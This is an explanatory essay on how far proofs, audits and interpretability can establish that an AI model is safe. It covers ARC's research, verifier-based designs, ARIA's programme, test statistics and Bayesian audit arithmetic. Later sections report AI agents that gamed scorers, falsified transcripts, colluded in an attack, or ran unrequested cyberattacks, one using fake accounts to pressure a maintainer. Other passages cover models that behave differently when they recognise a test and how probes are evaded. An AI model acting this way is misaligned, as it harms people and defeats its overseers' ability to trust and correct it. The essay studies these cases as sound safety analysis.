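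Trained networks, the ones that matter, are full of structure that makes it a bad guess to presume that their parts are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and feeding it to an estimator, and in its post it calls continued failure at this "a huge red flag". There is also a theoretical obstacle, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If that could happen to a model's weights, inspecting the finished model would be useless, which is why ARC wants to watch the training.

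ARC has postponed another part of the plan, detecting answers that look good for the wrong reasons, because nobody there can yet explain in detail how it would work. ARC also has not decided what behaviour to reward, so it still faces the problem of specifications.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises an objection that seems to me harder to answer than any of these. A search for explanations will concentrate on whatever accounts for a model's performance in training. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own ends, may contribute nothing to that performance. The search would somehow have to explain the scheming without also wasting effort on every other detail that doesn't affect performance.

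Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in the summer of 2026, separates two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Training finds regularities automatically, so a similar search might find explanations too, but he gives this second bet less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach is failing, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

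That autumn he said much the same to a wider audience. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him calling the work "a bank shot" with a 5% or 10% chance of game-changing success, though still probably the most promising option for its size. In the same interview, recorded in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. A 10% chance of a breakthrough is a good reason to fund the research, but a company that has to decide whether to deploy a model this winter cannot plan on it.

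### One proposed action, checked three times

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, whose *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in section 3, describe a family of designs in which the AI does not act directly. It proposes an action, and other components decide whether the action goes ahead. There are three of them:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically what could happen as a result;
- a *safety specification*, which defines what must not happen;
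- a *verifier*, which looks for a proof that the action meets the specification in the world model and, if it succeeds, issues the proof as a *certificate* that others can check.

Suppose two power lines, A and B, supply a city, and an AI proposes to disconnect A for repairs between 2 and 3 a.m. The world model contains these statements:

- The city will use between 60 and 85 megawatts during that hour.
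- Line B can carry 100 megawatts.
- If B is not overloaded, the chance that it breaks down during the hour is at most 1 in 100,000.
- With A disconnected, the city loses power only if B is overloaded or breaks down.

The specification is that the chance of a blackout during the hour must be at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier reasons as follows:

1. With A disconnected, B has to carry everything the city uses, which is at most 85 megawatts.
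2. 85 is less than 100, so B is not overloaded.
3. The city therefore loses power only if B breaks down, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 100,000.
4. This is below 1 in 10,000, so the action meets the specification.

These four lines are the certificate, so the repair can go ahead. Nobody had to understand or trust the AI, and the proof would be just as good if a hostile AI had made the same proposal.

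The world model gives a range for the city's electricity use rather than a single prediction, and the proof holds for every value in that range. If the range had extended to 110 megawatts, step 2 would have failed and the system would have blocked the repair, even if the city went on to use only 70. A cautious range can therefore block a repair that would have been safe. The design also includes a monitor that detects when use goes outside the range. If use reaches 90 megawatts at 2.20 a.m., which is more than the model allowed, a simpler backup system reconnects line A.

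Now suppose the repair crew's crane, which nobody had included in the world model, knocks down line B. The city loses power even though the certificate is still a correct proof.

### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

The most substantial public criticisms of this plan come from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and from Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One of the original proposal's co-authors has published replies.

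The crane illustrates the most general complaint, that mathematics can prove things about a model but not about the physical world. The reply accepts this but argues that a model can be incomplete without being wrong, as with the range of electricity use, and that a monitor can catch some of the mistakes. Every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are at least written down. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but remarks that it would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. I think that is a fair criticism of the name but a less fair one of the design, because the proof shows what follows from the assumptions and the monitor checks some of them, though a monitor that measures electricity use will not detect a crane.

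Biology is a harder case. A *DNA synthesis machine* makes genetic material to order, and it would be useful to prove that one will never make a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that nobody should expect such a proof, because predicting a virus's harm would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. The reply is that a much cruder test would be enough, even though it would reject some useful gene therapies. A virus has to get into cells, so a verifier could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any virus that might get in.

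The answer is clever because it replaces an impossible prediction with a cautious one, but it depends on a narrow idea of danger. A machine with this guarantee could still produce the genes for a toxin, which can kill without infecting anybody. Even the cruder test is beyond current capabilities, according to the reply itself.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the approach can handle human behavior. Another critic asked what a cautious but correct model of human psychology would look like, and how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. The published reply offers no such model. It says the approach suits areas with solid science behind them and fits poorly where the outcome depends on what individual people do. It also says that specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable because natural language is too open-ended.

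Narrowing the problem in the same way answers the objection that nobody can specify harm. A grid operator needs only a list of conditions the grid must avoid, not a general definition of harm. Sometimes that list can be short. The operator can let an untrusted controller run the grid as long as a verifier can show, a couple of steps ahead, that a trusted backup could still take over and return everything to normal. People can also read and debate a written specification, which is harder to do with preferences that training has put into a model's weights.

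These replies work for power grids, supply chains and factories, but not for most of what companies now deploy. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to argue that it is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration.

In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple describes keeping a superintelligent AI in a sealed container and giving it only problems with one right answer. For example, it might have to design a mask that meets a cost and a weight limit, with some 50 further criteria to break any ties. The AI could only give the one correct design or refuse, so it would have no freedom to hide a message or a trap in the design. Dalrymple guesses that tasks of this kind produce 5 to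 12% of GDP. That would be an enormous industry, but most of the economy would still have a reason to use AI without this restriction.

### ARIA changes its plan

The largest attempt to build any of this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple set it up in 2024 to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments to require *gatekeepers*, systems that let an AI's output through only with a proof.

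The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped choosing a team to develop the machine-learning side, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

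Dalrymple later left, and Nora Ammann took over. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containers that hold AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Verifying software of this kind is more likely to succeed than verifying biology, because an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that such software can be verified in principle.

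The world models are further off. In July, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that this part of the work was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes, but was still "all theory". He still considers the original plan technically possible, but gave it up for political reasons, chiefly that China's effort to make its own advanced chips had removed everyone's incentive to slow down and wait for proofs.

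So the most ambitious programme in the field no longer expects to protect the public directly from the most powerful models. It now aims to make other systems, such as operating systems and power grids, harder for a dangerous model to break. This seems a sensible use of the money, but it does not give a company evidence about the model it wants to release.

### When AI writes the proofs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the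 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result implies that scores like those in ARC's example cancel out over long enough ranges about as well as ARC had presumed.

It also weakens a standard argument against formal verification, that proofs about anything complicated take too much expert labour. Few human teams would want to write, or even read, a proof of 17 million lines. If AI can do this for prime numbers, it can presumably write much longer compact proofs than people have managed by hand. It may even help with the errors that add up. Gross and colleagues doubted that there was a short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small, but a proof checker can check a proof that is neither short nor readable. A proof of manageable length still has to exist, however, and nobody knows whether one does for a network with a trillion weights.

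The Riemann hypothesis was also an ideal case because its statement fits in a sentence and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on exactly what it says. Someone who wants to rely on the result has to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, but they can ignore the millions of lines of proof before it.

Few practical problems come with a statement like that. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is short. The company forgot to say that the output must contain everything in the input. A human programmer would not take the request so literally, but a system that searches for any program with a valid proof might.

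The omission is easy to spot in the sorting example, but the specification and world model for a power grid or a virus could run to thousands of pages. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so ARIA is spending part of its money on tools that help people examine these, for instance by generating surprising consequences. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI to help them, checking the scientific models on which the proofs depend. AI could certainly speed this up, and it might well have asked about the crane. But the design was meant to spare people from having to trust the AI, and they would be trusting it again if they let it write the world model as well as the proof.

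A company doesn't have to wait for any of this to benefit from proofs that take little work. It could ask for a proof that the container around its agents allows connections only to an approved list of addresses. The container is ordinary software, and the property is easy to write down. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, such a proof has an obvious use. But an agent also has to send its answers to somebody, and the proof does not cover what those answers contain.

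## How much a clean audit should count in a release decision

A company has no proof that the model itself, as opposed to the container around it, is safe. It has test results, a few explanations and its researchers' judgement. Simple arithmetic shows how much these can lower the chance of a disaster, though they can't remove it.

### What 10,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and testers run n independent trials that resemble real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that

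p ≤ 3/n

Ten thousand clean trials give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean trials.

The company in section 1 sent its model 100,000 dangerous requests and saw only refusals, so it can claim that at most 3 in 100,000 requests of that kind get through. This bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 1,000 requests and reworded each one a hundred times, the results may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials, and the bound would then be about 0.3%. The bound also assumes that requests are chosen at random, but attackers keep rewording one until it works.

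Many published evaluations don't give a bound. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n bound applies to a model's behavior in tests. It also applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model with evaluation awareness may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

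Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the others it fails at its normal rate p. Only n(1 − r) of the tests can reveal anything, so the bound becomes

p ≤ 3/(n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests as tests, the testers have in effect run only 100. A clean audit then bounds the failure rate at 3%, which allows up to 30 million failures at a billion uses a day. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests gives a bound. Testers rarely know what share of their tests the model recognises.

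Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a real case where the ordinary bound looks wrong. The model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios that Anthropic had designed to tempt it, which gives a bound of 3%. Once researchers weakened its internal signal that it was in a test, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of them (section 2). *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that most of the directions the researchers tried gave rates between 0 and 5%, and that random directions had no such effect. Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they do not conclude that it was scheming. Even the worst altered version did no worse than the previous model, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

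Later models recognise tests more often. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a benchmark and decrypted the answers. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to write that it may be in a test.

Anthropic tried to measure how evaluation awareness affected Claude Mythos 5.2 by looking at the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the internals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave almost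 no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the audit's results for evaluation awareness without that information.

The 43% of tests that a model recognises may well be the ones with the most obvious temptations, which testers need most. If they were a random sample, excluding them would make little difference. Ten thousand tests would count as 5,700, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%.

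An outside experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. It tested Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

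### From a clean audit to a probability

A hidden objective calls for a different calculation, because a model either has one or doesn't. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has one. It runs an internal audit that detects 80% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that have none. These numbers are invented. If the company audited 1,000 such models, it would expect these results:

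| | Alarm | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a hidden objective | 80 | 20 |
| 900 models without one | 45 | 855 |

Of the 875 models with a clean result, 20 have a hidden objective. A clean result therefore lowers the chance from 10% to 20/875, or 2.3%. An alarm raises it to 80/125, or 64%. This is *Bayes' rule*. If π is the chance before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance after a clean result is

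π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

If the model evades the audit and detection falls to 30%, a clean result leaves the chance at 7.6%. If it hides so well that the audit flags it only 5% of the time, the same rate as for an innocent model, the chance stays at 10%.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same point about testing in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. That is right if the model hides its objective perfectly, but a model that hides imperfectly will fail some of the tests, so passing them is some evidence that the objective is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how good models are at hiding, which the tests were supposed to help us find out.

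A second audit helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. An independent audit as good as the first would lower the chance from 2.3% to 0.5%. If the second audit misses the same 20 models, the chance stays at about 2.3%. Two teams that rely on the same probe, or that both read the model's written reasoning, would miss nearly the same models.

The starting figure matters too:

| Chance before the audit | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 30% detection |
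|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% |

Nobody has counted how many commercial models have hidden objectives, so the first column is a matter of judgement. People who disagree about it can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clean audit.

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on how much damage releasing a model with a hidden objective would do compared with a delay. If it would do 20 times as much, the company should release when the chance of a hidden objective is below 5%. A clean result then justifies release if the audit detects 80% of hidden objectives, but not if it detects 30%. If it would do 100 times as much, the limit is 1%, and the company needs the second, independent audit. At 1,000 times, a single audit would have to detect more than 99% of hidden objectives to justify release.

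### How often audits find what is there

The best-known attempt to measure detection is the exercise mentioned in section 2, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found this hidden objective.

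The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, and could only send the model prompts. The winning teams had both, and searching the training data was one of the ways to succeed, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, although Seth and Sankarapu present the game as a success for interpretability. It does suggest that an outside auditor with only a customer's access is in a bad position.

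The sample is also small, since only three teams had full access. All three succeeded, but a method that worked only 37% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing the same. And because every team studied the same model, the game is evidence about only one objective.

The figures for deception probes are better. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These rates apply to single answers, but the calculation above requires a rate for whole models. An auditor who inspects 1,000 answers from a perfectly honest model should expect about ten false alarms, and so has to decide how many alarms are enough to fail a model.

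The problem is worse once the model is deployed. Suppose it writes a billion answers a day and 1 in 100,000 is deceptive. The probe catches at least 9,500 of the 10,000 deceptive answers, but it also flags about 10 million honest ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged answers is deceptive. A person or another program has to sort through them. A model can also learn to evade a probe. Henry, who builds probes, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

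All these figures come from faults that researchers planted, and planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. The teams in the game knew there was something to find, whereas people auditing a commercial model don't know whether there is and have to decide when to stop looking. Researchers usually plant an objective with training examples written for the purpose, which auditors can find in the data. An objective that arose by accident might come from thousands of ordinary examples, none of which describes it.

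Anthropic's risk assessment relies partly on tests with planted faults. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the assessment, the company trained models to misbehave in many situations and found the misbehaviour easy to spot. It took this as a reason to think it would notice such misbehaviour in a real model, though it became less confident after the Hugging Face incident. The guide calls this part of the argument weak.

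At least one known audit miss was not part of a planned test. In July 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the open internet by mistake. It then disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. The search found three of the four incidents now known, and repeating it wouldn't have found the fourth if it had overlooked the same transcripts again.

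Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is good evidence, though Claude reviewed only about 2% of the transcripts.

### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests run on it. In 2026, Anthropic's cards regularly drew on interpretability.

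*Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment chapter in Mythos Preview's card, reports that when the model broke rules, its activations often contained representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. Anthropic found no coherent harmful goals in Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware of overstepping.

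This evidence is useful because it shows that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough. It also fits the pattern in section 4, where interpretability was better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. The cards can report that a representation of concealment was active in a particular transcript. But the value of "No coherent harmful goals found" depends on how often the audit would detect such goals if they existed, which nobody knows.

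Timing can also weaken an audit. Anthropic gave its alignment researchers 24 hours to test Mythos Preview before using it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Some of it arose over long tasks, which are hard to reproduce in a day.

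Anthropic's risk assessments follow the structure of the Bayes example above, though mostly without numbers. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues from prior expectations (the starting chance), an alignment assessment (the clean result), and the model's inability to undermine that assessment (the detection rate).

The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more detailed. It concludes that severe misalignment that shows up across many situations without Anthropic knowing about it is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the company actually used, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each argument makes such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

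Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If four independent arguments each cut the odds fivefold, together they would cut them 625-fold. But as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes, much of the case rests on an earlier claim that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If that claim is false, the clean record of earlier models and the clean assessment of the new one both lose much of their value, so they are not fully independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' covert abilities and evaluation awareness may be greater than it believes.

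In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests, not to interpretability, and it released the model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic usually gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", mostly with good results. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low. But if a company hasn't stated in advance what result would stop a release, outsiders can't tell how much the data affected the decision.

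### The model that OpenAI shelved

A bad result can be much easier to act on than a clean one. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI could act without knowing its tests' detection rate because it had seen the behaviour.

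The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In simulated cyber tests, the model carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity to see what the model would attempt. OpenAI later released the model. A company can reasonably release a model that behaves badly without its safeguards, but the case for release then depends on how well those safeguards work.

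OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In general, a pass that follows a failure should count for less than a first-attempt pass. Suppose a company audits a model up to five times, stopping when it passes and retraining it lightly after each failure. If the retraining never removes a hidden objective, and each audit independently has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance of detecting it all five times is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A model with a hidden objective would therefore eventually pass about two times out of three. If the chance of a hidden objective was 10% before the audits, a pass under this procedure leaves a 7% chance, compared with 2.3% after a single audit. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI worked this way, and retraining may remove the fault. But to judge a pass, outsiders need to know how many attempts came before it and what changed between them.

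### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network. It had left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, and had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI found that agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) later reported that no real-world harm resulted.

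This happened in nine of 43 runs (21%), but one agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the individual actions, so that rate is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

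These findings weaken two convenient kinds of evidence. When a company asks its model whether an action would be harmful, the model may answer correctly and then take the action anyway. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is also harder if the model writes a plausible excuse, because the monitor has to judge whether the excuse is valid.

A model's belief that it is being tested can push the results either way. Testers usually worry that a model will spot a test and behave well, but Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones and behaved badly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that can make this mistake about a real software maintainer can make it again after release.

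Newer models behaved better in these experiments. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either training has improved the models, or they have become better at detecting tests. Both explanations fit the clean results, but only the first is a reason to expect better behaviour after release. Weakening the model's internal signal for "this is a test", as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, can help distinguish them.

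### Investigating 1,200 agents from what they wrote

The attack on Hugging Face in the same month was much larger. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

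The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had tried to falsify this evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to alter or delete them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained at least one successful falsification. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule out having missed some.

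Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that people did not notice for some time. One agent's summary failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it made the same kind of error, suggesting that the first summary might have overstated the concern. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

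As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the internals of the models. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

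Henry argues that readings from inside the model would have been valuable because they do not depend on what the agents chose to write. This is a good argument for keeping such a model available after an incident, since researchers could replay the transcripts through it and study the activations. It is less clear that they would have learned much, because this incident involved large models, agents and long chains of reasoning, and Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with all three.

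A simpler method might have been enough. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time. An audit's detection rate has to account for the chance that the audit is not running. If the audit in the Bayes example covered only half of the cases, it would detect 40% of hidden objectives and raise half as many false alarms, and the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result would be 6.4%.

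Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of what companies claim about safety is still too general and imprecise for outsiders to confirm or disprove. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can form their own view instead of relying on an auditor's verdict. Readers who start from 1% and from 50% could then each work out what a clean audit means for them, provided that the auditors also published their detection rate. The Hugging Face investigators partly did this by describing their methods in an appendix, but they did not publish their code or the prompts they gave the AI agents.

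## What other fields accept instead of a full explanation

Patients let surgeons operate on them although nobody can explain what happens in a surgeon's brain. Some people argue that companies should be able to deploy AI on similar terms:

1. Societies already license surgeons, some drugs and much machinery because they perform well under supervision, without a full explanation of how they work.
2. AI systems are similar in the ways that matter.
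3. Societies can therefore license AI systems without an explanation of how they work.

The first premise fits medicine better than aircraft, and the second is more plausible for a program that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Psychiatrists still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods, but they have prescribed it for decades because patients who take it do better.

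A convincing explanation can do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought that taking more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Trials showed that this theory was wrong. Researchers also had reason to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death than people who were not.

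Some writers on medical ethics conclude that a hospital should use the most accurate diagnostic system it can get, even if nobody can explain it. Suppose an opaque system misses 5 of every 100 cancers and a readable one misses 8. Choosing the readable system would leave three more of those cancers undiagnosed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that such a choice is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, and that a more accurate one helps nobody if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* offers a middle course, arguing that even approximate explanations of an opaque system can make doctors who use it more accurate.

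An accurate model can also mislead when it predicts something other than what the decision depends on. One model, trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, rated those with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have sent away people who needed intensive care. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed its accuracy. Someone could have caught the problem by examining what the model had learned or by running a trial of using it to send patients home, though a trial can replace an explanation only for the decision it tests.

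### Judges and the double standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people don't meet this standard either. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but hunches and first impressions also influence the decision, and the stated reasons may be rationalisations that the judge sincerely believes. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they think the explanation should name the few factors that mattered most, as a judge's does, rather than describe the system's inner workings.

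Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people ask more of machines than of humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions (reported in Young, 2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human decisions are opaque but denies that this makes them comparable to AI decisions. The hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly and are similar from one person to the next, so people know roughly how others go wrong. A biased judge, for example, is usually biased in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly and differ in their design, data and goals, so a new one may fail in a way nobody has seen. Hill adds that if new kinds of people appeared as quickly and varied as much, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

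This is a good reason to treat AI differently, but it isn't yet a reason to require explanations. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had observed it for a long time. On this view, a long record could substitute for an explanation. But companies replace their models every few months, so no model builds up a long record.

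### Licensing a use instead of a model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy* (section 4), Konrad and colleagues suggest an alternative to requiring explanations, based on how surgeons are licensed. Surgeons must pass exams and practise under supervision, they are monitored, and they can lose their licence. The paper proposes similar institutional checks for AI, with institutions authorising particular uses of a model rather than the model in general.

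Their reason is that a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex management problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A hospital might therefore let a model draft letters but not diagnose patients on its own.

Each use would have to meet six requirements. The last column gives the authors' rating of how well US medicine meets them for AI:

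| Requirement | Problem it addresses | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Ability varies between similar tasks | High |
| Independent checks | Developers' own evidence may be incomplete or biased | High |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | Low |
| Accountability | Somebody has to answer for harm | High |
| Appeal | The people affected notice errors that evaluators miss | Medium |
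| Revocation | New evidence may show that the use should stop | Medium |

The institution withholds authorisation if a use fails one of the six requirements, however well it meets the other five. Meeting all six only makes a use eligible for authorisation, and somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

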